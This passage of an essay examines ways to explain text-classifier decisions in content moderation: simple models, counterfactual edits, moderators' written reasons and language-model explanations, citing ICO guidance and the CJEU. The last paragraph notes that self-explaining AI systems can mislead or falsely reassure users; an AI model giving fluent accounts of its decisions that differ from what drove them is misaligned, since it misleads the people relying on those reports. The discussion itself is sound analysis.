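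But text makes these models harder to read. The ICO notes that a decision tree or list with thousands of features is difficult to follow, and Witzel and colleagues consider even 100 features nearly impossible to understand. A vocabulary can easily contain thousands of words. A logistic regression on single words also can't handle "not bad" if each word lowers the output on its own, because two reductions can't add up to an increase. A developer can add pairs of words as features, but 10,000 words form 100 million ordered pairs. Choosing a simple model can therefore replace a misleading explanation with an accurate one but make the classifier worse. That is often an improvement, since the weakness is at least visible, but it may mean more wrong decisions.

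A minimal rewrite, also known as a counterfactual explanation, is the smallest edit that would change the decision. This is close to what the CJEU suggested, and anyone with access to the classifier can confirm it by submitting the edited text. But there may be many such edits, and the ICO warns that the choice among them can seem arbitrary. Either replacing the slur with "name" or deliberately misspelling it might change the decision on the victim's post, but showing users the misspelling would teach abusers how to evade the filter. An edit can also be useless to the person who receives it, as when it would require a patient to change the history in a medical note.

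People who write reasons for a decision can refer to a rule, take account of the speaker and explain why a quotation is or isn't acceptable. Górski compares this with a judge, who may rely on an expert but can't justify a judgment by saying only that the expert decided the case. However, people's stated reasons can differ from what led them to a decision. A moderator who accepts nearly every flag from a classifier may invent a respectable reason for each one. Written reasons are most useful when the moderator reads the post before seeing the classifier's score and has the time and authority to disagree with it, though giving moderators these conditions is expensive on a large platform.

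A language model could write the reasons with less work, but this brings back the original problem in a more persuasive form. The ICO warns that systems which explain themselves can mislead users or falsely reassure them, especially if they seem human. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* questions whether there is reliable evidence that explanations of AI outputs suit these legal purposes. A fluent paragraph about why a post broke the rules needs the same tests as a list of scores, but readers are less likely to ask for them.
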